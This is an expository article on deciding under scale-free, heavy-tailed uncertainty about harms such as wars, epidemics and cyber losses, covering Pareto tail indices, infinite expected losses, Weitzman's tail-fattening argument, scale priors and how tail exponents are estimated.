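# Deciding under scale-free uncertainty about how large a harm will be

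## What does it mean for a harm to have no typical size?

Decision theory's standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. This works well for many everyday risks. It can fail for harms such as wars, pandemics, earthquakes and large cyberattacks, where the next event may do slight damage or ten thousand times more, and no size in between is typical. This kind of uncertainty is called "scale-free". The average loss then depends mostly on extremes so rare that nobody may have seen one yet, and economists, insurers and philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases.

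### Heights and wars

Adult height has a typical size. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average height of 175.1 cm among 2,690 American men aged 20 and over, with nine in ten between 162.2 and 187.2 cm. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, so the tallest was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. A carpenter building a doorway for a stranger can plan for 175 cm plus a margin and will almost never be badly wrong.

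Wars have no typical size that anyone could plan around. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war (half were smaller, half larger) killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many. The list includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it spans a little over four orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

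The median height of American men is 175.2 cm and the mean, which is the total divided by the number of cases, is 175.1 cm, so it hardly matters which one we quote. The choice matters much more for epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, about 64 times the median, so neither figure is much use for describing a typical epidemic.

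In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines Americans whose heights keep their real average but follow the same kind of distribution as war sizes. About 180 million of them would stand only 17 cm tall. Nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would measure many tiny people in a row and then meet one tall enough to shift the average.

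### Expected loss and expected utility

The exceedance probability, written P(X > x), is the chance that a harm X is larger than a given size x. The median is the size at which that chance equals one half. The expected loss is the mean calculated from probabilities instead of records, by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected loss of 10 deaths, and so does a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths.

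Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The rule of maximising expected utility is to pick the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rule favours carrying it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving it now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the rule favours leaving it. Applying the rule to harms therefore requires knowing how much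 worse a million deaths are than a thousand, not only that they are worse.

If every death counts as equally bad, maximising expected utility means minimising the expected loss, including the cost of any precaution. But Clauset and colleagues suggest that one war with 500,000 deaths is arguably worse than several smaller ones because of its indirect consequences, and anyone who agrees will give extreme outcomes even more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to it. Heavy-tailed harms can raise that challenge even when they are of a familiar kind, such as deaths in war.

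### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a harm with no typical size is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest size m, and for every size x above m

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If m is 1,000 deaths, the chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 1 in 10 at α = 0.5, 1 in 100 at α = 1, and 1 in 1,000 at α = 1.5.

Suppose that a harm has already passed some size x. The chance that it goes on to pass k times that size is

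P(X > kx given X > x) = (m/kx)^α ÷ (m/x)^α = k^(−α).

The answer does not depend on the size x. At α = 1, an event that has passed 1,000 deaths has a one-in-ten chance of passing 10,000, and an event that has passed a million has the same chance of passing ten million. A distribution with this property is called scale-free. Newman proves that power laws, in which probability varies as a fixed power of size, are the only scale-free distributions. This is because if each tenfold increase in size multiplies the chance by the same factor, a hundredfold increase multiplies it by that factor squared and a thousandfold increase by its cube, as a power of size does.

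Human heights are not scale-free. Half of American men exceed 175.2 cm and one in twenty exceeds 187.2 cm, so among men above the median, one in ten is at least 7% taller than the median. If heights were scale-free, one in ten of the men over 187.2 cm would be at least another 7% taller, or over 200 cm. Under a normal curve with the same mean and 95th percentile, only about one in 140 would be. The normal curve has a thin tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given size falls exponentially or faster as the size increases. In a heavy tail, as the term is used here, that probability falls roughly as a power of the size.

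Real harms follow the Pareto form only in their upper range, if they follow it at all. Clauset fits it only to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For epidemics, even the form is disputed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found them compatible with a power law, but also with distributions whose tails eventually fall faster.

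### What each decade adds to the expected loss

Most of the trouble with averages comes from how much each decade adds to the expected loss. Decade k, counting from zero, runs from 10^k × m to 10^(k+1) × m. The chance that the harm lands in decade k is proportional to 10^(−αk), and the losses in that decade are proportional to 10^k. The decade therefore adds an amount proportional to the product, 10^((1−α)k), to the expected loss.

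At α = 1 the exponent is zero, and every decade adds the same amount. At α = 0.5 each decade adds about 3.2 times as much as the one before, and at α = 1.5 about a third as much. With m = 1,000, the additions to the expected loss, in deaths, come out like this:

| Size of the event (deaths) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,162 | 2,303 | 2,051 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6,838 | 2,303 | 649 |
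| 100,000 to 1 million | 21,623 | 2,303 | 205 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 68,377 | 2,303 | 65 |

The three cases barely differ in the smallest decade but differ by a factor of about a thousand in the largest. At α = 0.5, only about 2% of events fall between one and ten million deaths, but they account for more than two thirds of the column's total. Extending the sum to 8 billion deaths, roughly the whole of humanity, raises the total at α = 0.5 from 99,000 to about 2.8 million, but at α = 1.5 only from 2,970 to 3,000. The median at α = 0.5 is 4,000 deaths either way.

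If the sizes have no upper limit, the additions at α = 1 or below never die away, and the expected loss is infinite. The same reasoning covers the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is the usual measure of spread. Squared losses grow in proportion to 10^(2k), so each decade adds an amount proportional to 10^((2−α)k), and the sum stays finite only when α is above 2. That leaves three regimes:

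- α of 1 or less: infinite mean, and infinite variance with it.
- α above 1 and up to 2: finite mean, infinite variance.
- α above 2: both finite.

*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "extremely heavy-tailed" for the first regime and "moderately heavy-tailed" for everything above it.

Several harms seem to belong in the first regime or near its edge. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, gather published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, the same range for cyber losses, around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. An infinite mean is a feature of the model. Cirillo and Taleb call the infinite mean of epidemic deaths only apparent, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Giving the model a ceiling,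 a largest loss that it allows, does not solve the problem at α = 0.5, because the answer then depends on where the ceiling goes, as in the jump from 99,000 to 2.8 million. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the records better, and warn that capping them can give varying or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds the caveat that nobody can be sure that any real dataset comes from such a model.

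### Exponents that differ by one

Anyone who looks up a tail index should check which exponent the source prints. Many papers describe a power law by its density, the curve whose area between two sizes is the probability of landing between them. The density of the Pareto distribution falls as x^(−(α+1)), so its exponent is one more than the tail index. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026), on power cuts, states that the probabilities of the different event sizes fall with slope α + 1 on logarithmic axes. Newman and Clauset both write α for the density exponent. Clauset's figure of 1.53 for wars is therefore a tail index of 0.53, which makes wars at least ten times as deadly about 3.4 times rarer. A reader who took 1.53 for the tail index would make them 34 times rarer and wrongly conclude that the mean is finite.

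The density exponent is easy to confuse with the tail index α, and even specialists do so in print. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) fit a power law to cyber incidents with several victims each, using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Their density exponent is 1.74. They correctly conclude that an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer, which follows from a tail index of 0.74. But their equation uses 1.74 as the exponent, which would make the event 55 times rarer. Cirillo and Taleb use a third convention, the reciprocal ξ = 1/α, in which a larger number means a heavier tail. Their estimate of ξ = 1.62 for epidemics corresponds to an α of about 0.62.

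### Variation in the world and uncertainty in belief

People use the same curves to describe both variation among past events and uncertainty about a single event. Half of the 95 wars on the list killed fewer than 7,900 people in battle, which is a fact about the past two centuries. A war that has just begun will end with one death toll, and a spread of probabilities over that toll describes what a forecaster knows. A better-informed forecaster could have a narrower spread.

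Clauset and colleagues find that, from one year of a war to the next, battle deaths are about as likely to rise by a factor of 10 or even 100 as to fall by the same factor. Large civil wars are an exception and tend to calm down. Repeated multiplication by such factors can account for the spread of sizes among past wars. It also makes the final toll of an ongoing civil war extremely uncertain, even if the war began small.

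The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the probabilities in expected utility theory may be degrees of belief or objective chances. The arithmetic by decade is the same for both, but they differ in what could show them to be wrong. An insurer who covers earthquakes can check a tail index against a long record of earthquakes. A harm that has never happened has no such record, and the heavy tail may come entirely from ignorance about its scale.

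In practice, people often estimate such a harm from a record of similar events, and the estimate then depends heavily on which record they choose. The median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle. For civil wars since 1946, Clauset and colleagues give a median of 684, which is lower partly because the civil-war data include much smaller conflicts. Still, if one forecaster classed a new conflict as a war between states and another classed it as a civil war, their starting estimates would differ by a factor of more than ten.

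## Why does not knowing the scale produce a heavy tail?

A forecaster who cannot tell whether a new conflict belongs with wars between states or with civil wars can take a weighted average of the size distributions for the two. This averaging makes the tail heavier. If the candidate distributions span a wide enough range of scales, their average follows a power law even when each has a thin tail. The heavy tail then comes entirely from not knowing the scale.

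### An exponential loss with an unknown rate

The exponential distribution is a standard thin-tailed model of a loss. With rate λ, its mean is 1/λ and the probability of a loss greater than x is P(X > x) = e^(−λx). If the mean is 1,000 deaths, the chance of more than 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose the mean is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 deaths. The chance of more than 50,000 deaths is about 2 in 10^22 with the smaller mean and 1 in 148 with the larger. The average is 1 in 297, about half the second figure, because the smaller mean contributes almost nothing. The averaged distribution still has a thin tail, since far enough out it falls exponentially at the rate set by the larger mean. A power law requires a range of possible means with no upper limit, so that the corresponding rates get arbitrarily close to zero.

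The gamma distribution supplies such candidates. It describes belief about λ with the density

f(λ) = b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a),

where a is the shape, b is itself called the rate of the gamma distribution, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average value of λ is a/b. To find the chance of a loss above x, multiply the chance under each λ by the density of that λ and integrate over all λ from zero to infinity:

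P(X > x) = ∫ e^(−λx) f(λ) dλ = (b^a / Γ(a)) ∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+x)λ) dλ.

The last integral has the same form as the gamma density, with b + x in place of b, so it equals Γ(a)/(b+x)^a. The two Γ(a) terms cancel and leave

P(X > x) = (b/(b+x))^a.

When x is much larger than b, this is close to (b/x)^a, a power law with tail index a. The power law arises because only candidates with rates of about 1/x or less leave much chance of a loss above x, and a gamma belief gives those rates a total probability roughly proportional to x^(−a). A smaller a means the forecaster gives more probability to very low rates.

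In each column below, the average value of λ is 1 per 1,000 deaths.

| Chance of more than | λ known exactly | a = 3, b = 3,000 | a = 1, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 37% | 42% | 50% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.0045% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 deaths | effectively zero | 0.0025% | 1.0% |

The expected loss in the last column is infinite, although every candidate has a finite mean. The expected loss is the average of those means, which is b/(a−1) when a is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

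An insurer can get a and b from its record of past losses. *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) considers an insurer whose losses are exponential with an unknown mean θ. The insurer starts with a standard belief about θ, a density proportional to 1/θ. After n losses that add up to S, its belief about the next loss is the formula above with a = n and b = S, so the tail index equals the number of past losses. After one loss, the expected next loss is infinite. After two, it is finite but the variance is infinite. After 50, the curve is close to an exponential except at extreme sizes. The losses themselves have a thin tail throughout, and a long enough record would show it.

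A normal distribution also produces a heavy-tailed forecast when its spread is unknown. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, Weitzman (2007) assumed a known mean and again used a starting density proportional to 1 over the unknown, in this case the spread. After n observations, the forecast follows Student's t distribution, which looks much like the normal curve in the middle but has a power-law tail of index n.

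### Weitzman's precautionary tale

Both examples used a convenient family of distributions. Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, showed that the mechanism is more general. He describes a tail by its slimming rate, the chance per unit of size that a harm that has reached size x will stop there. An exponential distribution has a constant slimming rate of λ, and a Pareto distribution has a rate of α/x, which falls as the harm grows.

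Weitzman assumes that each candidate's slimming rate is a common curve h(x) multiplied by a number λ, which the decision maker does not know. The averaged distribution's slimming rate is then h(x) times a weighted average of the possible values of λ. The weight on each value is its original probability multiplied by the chance, under that value, of a harm at least as large as x. Candidates with a high λ make large harms very unlikely, so they lose weight as x grows. The weighted average therefore falls from the ordinary mean of λ towards the lowest value that has any probability, and the fattest-tailed candidate increasingly determines the averaged distribution's slimming rate.

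The size a harm has already reached is evidence about λ, so a harm that is known to be bad is, in Weitzman's words, "likely worse than you think". If losses are exponential with a known mean of 1,000 deaths, the expected number of further deaths is always 1,000, however many people have died. If λ is uncertain, with a = 3 and b = 3,000, the expected number of further deaths is 1,500 at the start and 6,500 once 10,000 people have died.

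Precautionary principles are usually rules for emphasising the worst case when people cannot put probabilities on the outcomes. Weitzman borrows the name because his decision maker does something similar while following ordinary Bayesian rules, which give every unknown a probability and then average. For the worst outcomes, that person acts as if the fattest-tailed candidate distributions were correct. The calculation includes no extra dislike of uncertainty. Weitzman's principle covers only probabilities, not how much anyone should spend on prevention.

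How heavy the tail is depends on the lowest λ that the decision maker considers possible. If λ cannot be below some positive value, the average of the exponentials still has an exponential tail eventually, as it did with two candidates. If the candidates are Pareto distributions, λ is the tail index, and a gamma belief about it produces an average that falls more slowly than any power of x. The expected loss is then infinite even if the most likely tail indices are well above 1, because the gamma distribution gives some probability to values below 1.

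Weitzman applied this idea to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists, who each estimated a temperature that climate sensitivity had a 25% chance of exceeding and a higher one that it had a 5% chance of exceeding. The gap between the two temperatures ranged from 0.6°C to 4°C. Weitzman converted each gap into the rate of an exponential tail starting at 4.5°C and fitted a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about 5.5 to the rates. He then averaged the exponential tails over this distribution and compared the result with a single exponential tail that had the average rate. If warming exceeds 4.5°C, the chance that it exceeds 5°C is 59% under the averaged tail and 58% under the single exponential. The chance that it exceeds 12°C is 0.66% under the averaged tail and 0.03% under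 the single exponential.

The exercise treats disagreement among 14 experts as a random sample of possible tails and extends each expert's tail far beyond the 5% level they were asked about. Weitzman himself calls it "extremely crude". He chose the word "tale" for his title because he had a class of examples but no general theory.

### Complete ignorance of scale

A gamma belief still includes some information about scale, since b marks roughly where the power law takes over. Someone might not have even that information. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed that a quantity x known only to be positive should get a density proportional to 1/x, because the rule then gives the same answer whether one works with x or with a power of it, such as its square.

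The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), supported the same density with an argument about units. Two people whose watches run at different speeds are estimating the rate of the same process. Neither has any idea of the time scale, so Jaynes holds that they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same density f. They should also give the same probability to the same physical possibility. If one person's numbers are always q times the other's, these two demands together require

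f(x) = q f(qx) for every positive q.

Setting x = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density must be proportional to 1/x.

This argument about the scale of a distribution also applies to the harm itself. Suppose the harm x is an unknown scale s multiplied by a random factor. If the density of s is proportional to 1/s, then the density of x is proportional to 1/x, whatever the distribution of the random factor.

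Under this density every decade gets the same probability. There are infinitely many decades above any given size and infinitely many below it, so equal probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1. A proper probability distribution therefore needs a floor L and a ceiling U. Jaynes accepts this, noting that people know something about the scale in any real problem, and that nobody is unsure whether an earthly object is the size of an atom or of the galaxy. He holds that the 1/x form still applies between the limits.

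The lecture notes *Ignorance pdfs* point out that a density proportional to 1/x between the limits L and U is the same as a uniform density for the logarithm of x. This log-uniform distribution has a median of √(LU), the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a mean of (U − L)/ln(U/L).

| Range of possible deaths | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 million | 10,000 | 5.4 million |
| 1 to 1 billion | 31,600 | 48 million |
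| 1 to 8 billion | 89,400 | 351 million |
| 1,000 to 100 million | 316,000 | 8.7 million |

Raising the ceiling from 100 million to 1 billion multiplies the median by about 3 and the mean by about 9. Raising the floor from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the median by 32 but the mean by only 1.6. All decades are equally likely, but losses in each are ten times as large as in the one below. The top decade therefore supplies 90% of the mean in every row, even though its probability is only 1 in 9 when the range runs from 1 to 1 billion.

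The mean therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, which is often the figure forecasters know least about. One dispute over the "dismal theorem" that Weitzman published in 2009 is whether a ceiling removes this difficulty.

### Can a probability distribution express ignorance?

A log-uniform distribution from 1 to 100 million deaths gives a 1-in-8 chance of more than 10 million. That is a strong claim for someone who claims to know nothing about the scale. The probability also depends on which quantity we assume is log-uniform. Changing units or taking powers makes no difference, so if the radius of a blast is log-uniform, the area it destroys is too. But many quantities are not related this simply.

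Suppose an epidemic's death toll grows tenfold with every month before containment, from 10 deaths after one month to 100 million after eight. One forecaster treats the death toll as log-uniform and gets a median of 31,600 and a mean of 6.2 million. Another treats the number of months as log-uniform and gets a median of about 670 and a mean of 2.8 million. Both claim not to know the scale, and both have the same evidence.

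The philosopher John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, but one of his examples favours the 1/x density. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine, x, is between 1/2 and 2. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns x into 1/x and leaves the problem unchanged. A density proportional to 1/x keeps the same form after the swap, but a uniform density does not.

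However, greater ignorance allows more swaps, and together they can rule out every density. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x with 1 − x gives an equally good description, so x must be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. Norton finds another swap, x′ = 1 − √(2x − x²), that also reverses itself when applied twice. It pairs 0.5 with about 0.13, so x must also be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above 0.13. Both conditions can hold only if x has no chance of falling between 0.13 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the probability everywhere else.

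Norton also objects to the argument about units. If one observer measures in minutes and the other in seconds, and both know this, they are not in the same state of knowledge, because they know that one set of numbers is 60 times the other. The problem is clearer for death tolls, because one death is a natural unit that everybody recognises.

Jaynes had already answered part of this objection. He recommended the 1/x density only for a positive quantity known to act as a scale. The forecaster must first say which changes would leave the problem the same. In the epidemic example, this means deciding whether the toll or the delay has an unknown scale, which takes some knowledge of epidemics. Jaynes later admitted, in a 1973 paper that Norton quotes, that some problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can meet every demand. The reply supports using the log-uniform distribution to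 state the belief that every decade between two limits is equally likely, but it does not show that someone who knows nothing must hold that belief.

The case for the 1/x density is stronger when past losses are available, because its forecasts can then be checked against outcomes. Gerrard and Tsanakas imagine many insurers who each estimate the mean of an exponential loss from ten past losses and hold enough money to cover all but 0.1% of future losses. If the insurers treat their estimates as exact, about 0.52% of them will run short, five times the intended share. If they instead start from a density proportional to 1/θ for the unknown mean θ and average over it, the heavy tail of the resulting forecast corrects the error, and exactly 0.1% will run short whatever the true mean is. The same formula gives 0.05% for a flat starting density and 0.19% for one proportional to 1/θ².

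The guarantee assumes that the insurers know at least which family of distributions the losses come from, such as the exponential. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, explain that exact agreement is possible when the problem has a suitable set of symmetries, such as changes of scale, and that forecasters must otherwise rely on approximations. Supposedly neutral starting beliefs can then lead to different predictions of extremes. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) compared three such starting beliefs in a study of ocean storms. A flat density tended to predict too many large values and the other two too few, and the study used a compromise between the flat density and one of the others.

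Changing the starting belief changes how heavy the tail is, but often does not make it thin. In Gerrard and Tsanakas's example, a starting density proportional to 1/θ^ν gives a tail index of n + ν − 1 after n observed losses, so raising ν by one has the same effect on the index as observing one more loss. For a harm that has never happened, n = 0, and the 1/θ density gives no usable forecast until someone chooses a floor and a ceiling.

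## Why is the expected loss so hard to estimate?

A forecaster with a record of past losses does not have to start from ignorance of scale. One option is to estimate the tail index from the record and calculate the expected loss from that. For a Pareto distribution with smallest size m and α above 1, the expected loss is

mα/(α − 1).

When α is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in α changes the mean a great deal. The median hardly moves. With m = 1,000 deaths:

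| Tail index α | Median | Mean, no ceiling | Mean, ceiling of 8 billion | Events that supply half of the mean with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,587 | 3,000 | 3,000 | largest 1 in 8 |
| 1.1 | 1,878 | 11,000 | 8,800 | largest 1 in 2,048 |
| 1.05 | 1,935 | 21,000 | 11,500 | largest 1 in 2.1 million |
| 1.01 | 1,986 | 101,000 | 14,800 | largest 1 in 2.5 × 10^30 |

At α = 1.5, half of the mean comes from the largest eighth of events, and even a short record will contain several of those. At α = 1.01, half of it comes from events that would each kill at least 10^33 people, which is impossible. Capping the death toll at the human population removes such events, but the means in the table still differ by a factor of five.

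Uncertainty about α also raises the expected loss, because the mean rises more when α falls than it drops when α rises by the same amount. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) proves this for α above 1. For example, if α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, the two possible means are 11 and 2.1 times the minimum loss, and their average is 6.6. Using the average α of 1.5 would give a mean of only 3 times the minimum. A forecaster who uses the best single guess for α therefore underestimates the expected loss.

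### What a record of losses leaves out

The forecaster could average the past losses instead of using the curve, but a single war can greatly change that average. Clauset and colleagues count 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths. Adding the Second World War as a 39th would raise the average to about 517,000.

If the true mean is finite, the average of past losses approaches it as the record grows, but the approach can be slow. When the variance is also finite, the typical error of the average eventually shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of losses, so four times the data halves the error. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of the sum of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which shrinks only as n^(−(1−1/α)). Halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data, which is 8 times at α = 1.5 and 2,048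 times at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, someone with ten years of losses would need about 20,000 years of them to halve the error.

These rates describe long records, and the average of a short record can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculates how many losses it takes to get an average as stable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, it takes 543. For α of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, his approximation gives more than a billion times as many observations as for the normal distribution.

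The sample mean also tends to be too low. At α = 1.1, half of the true mean comes from losses more than 1,024 times the minimum, and a record of 100 losses has only about a 5% chance of containing one. In half of all such records, no loss exceeds 92 times the minimum, and the average loss in those records is about 4 times the minimum, while the true mean is 11 times. The sample mean is still correct on average over many records, but only because the few that contain a giant loss overestimate the mean by enough to offset the low estimates most forecasters will get.

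If α is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average loss tends to climb as more losses are recorded. At α = 0.5, doubling the number of recorded losses roughly doubles the average.

Such records can also contain long quiet stretches that look like progress. Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars between states began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the slowdown, he simulated histories that kept each war's real starting date but drew its size at random from the record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at the slower rate, it would take about another 100 years to distinguish the change from chance.

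### Estimating the tail index

The tail index is easier to learn than the mean. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed losses most probable. For n losses x₁ to xₙ that are all at least m, it is

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

and its standard error is about α/√n. The logarithms keep any single loss from dominating. A loss of twice the minimum adds 0.7 to the sum, and a loss of a thousand times the minimum adds only 6.9.

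An estimate of the tail index α can look precise and still leave the mean very uncertain. Suppose that 100 tail events give an estimate of 1.1, with a standard error of 0.11. If α is one standard error higher, at 1.21, the mean is 5.8 times the minimum. If α is one standard error lower, at 0.99, the mean is infinite. Near α = 1.1, estimating the mean with a standard error of a tenth of the mean would take about 10,000 tail events, all drawn from an exact Pareto distribution.

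*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* shows how much less data an index of large outage events needs when it uses the logarithms of event sizes. To reach a standard error of 10%, the logarithmic index needed 199 large events, or about two years of one utility's data. An index built from the sizes themselves needed 1,090 events and almost twelve years, even with a ceiling of 5,000 outages per event. However, the logarithmic index measures the typical order of magnitude of a large event, not the expected number of outages.

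The same data show how pooling different kinds of event can mislead a forecaster. The index is 1.3 for all 558 large events, which implies a finite mean, but 1.03 for the 280 caused by trees and 0.50 for the 29 caused by weather. Weather contributes too few events to affect the pooled estimate much. Yet if these power laws continued far enough, weather would cause nearly all of the largest events, much as the fattest-tailed candidate dominates Weitzman's average. A forecast based on the pooled index would then underestimate how often the largest events occur.

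Forecasters must also decide where the tail begins. If they set the threshold too low, they include losses that do not follow the power law, and if they set it too high, they throw away useful data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman choose the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data above it. Their method worked well in simulations with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail, far more than anyone has for wars or epidemics.

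An older method, still tempting because it is simple, is to fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tried this on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. Two such fits gave 0.39 and 0.19, which wrongly imply an infinite mean, and the standard errors were too small to reveal the error. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50 on the same data.

### Telling a power law from its rivals

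Maximum likelihood returns a tail index α for any set of losses, whether or not they follow a power law, so a separate test of the distribution's shape is necessary. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the estimate depends on the losses only through their geometric mean, so two sets of losses with very different shapes can give the same α.

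Clauset, Shalizi and Newman test whether data follow a power law in three steps. They first estimate the threshold and the index. Next, they measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the cumulative distribution of the data. Finally, they check whether a true power law would often produce a gap that large, by simulating thousands of datasets from the fitted power law, fitting each one afresh and measuring its gap. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a larger gap than the real data. A small p-value counts against the power law, and they reject it at 0.1 or below.

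The third step compares the power law with other curves that look similar over the observed range:

- Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve.
- A truncated power law multiplies the power-law density by e^(−λx), so that very large losses become much rarer.
- A stretched exponential has an exceedance probability of e^(−λx^β). When β is below 1, it falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law.

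The analyst calculates how probable the observed losses are under each fitted curve, then checks whether the ratio of these probabilities differs from one by more than chance would produce. All three rivals have a finite mean, so this comparison can determine whether the expected loss exists.

Goodness-of-fit tests are often inconclusive when the record is small. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential distribution, their test on average failed to reject the power law. A high p-value from a hundred events is therefore weak evidence for a power law. They also warn that curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different frequencies for events larger than any on record, and these events matter most to the expected loss.

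### Cyber losses

Henderson and colleagues first built their record by giving a language model the text of cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and having it label each claim as a one-off or part of a wider event. More than 5,000 claims belonged to over 150 events with at least two victims each. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. Because policies have deductibles and limits, insured losses don't show the full cost of an event, so the researchers ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The top ten included all four events from those years that appear on an earlier list of cyber catastrophes.

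The power law passed the test with p = 0.524. In 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the lognormal and the truncated power law fitted slightly better on average, but not by more than chance would produce. The authors kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They report that the frequency falls 5- to 7-fold with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85. The mean is therefore infinite unless there is an upper limit on size.

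They then projected how often events larger than any in their data would occur, measuring each event's size in multiples of MOVEit, the 2023 theft of data from users of a file-transfer program. They assumed that an event the size of MOVEit causes a loss of $2 billion. The last column below divides each loss by its return period, the average number of years between such events.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Average return period | Standard deviation across resamples | Loss per year of waiting |
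|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years | $1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues describe a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion as "catastrophic, but not extraordinary" compared with natural disasters, and find this encouraging for cyber insurers. The last column is less encouraging, because each larger size of loss adds more to the average annual loss than the one before it. The average therefore depends on events well beyond the 206-year one and on how large losses can get.

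The 206 years is also an average of return periods over the resampled fits, which makes the event look rarer than the fits imply. Suppose one fit gives a return period of 50 years and another gives 950, for an average of 500 years. The corresponding annual chances are 2% and about 0.1%, which average just over 1%, or once in 95 years. The standard deviation of the actual return periods is three times their average, so the gap in the real calculation could be large.

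The only check against history also suggests that the projection is too low. It gives one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, such an event would cost $10 billion, and the earlier list of catastrophes contains nine that large between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on that list date from before 2005 and that victim counts match losses only loosely.

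That loose match also affects whether the mean cost is infinite. If the cost of an event grows as the number of victims to the power β, the tail index for cost is 0.74/β. When cost is proportional to victims, β is 1, so the index stays at 0.74 and the mean is infinite. If β is below 0.74, the index is above 1 and the mean is finite. The paper cites evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as data breaches get larger, which would put β below 1. Its data are good evidence that victim counts have an extremely heavy tail, but weaker evidence that dollar losses do.

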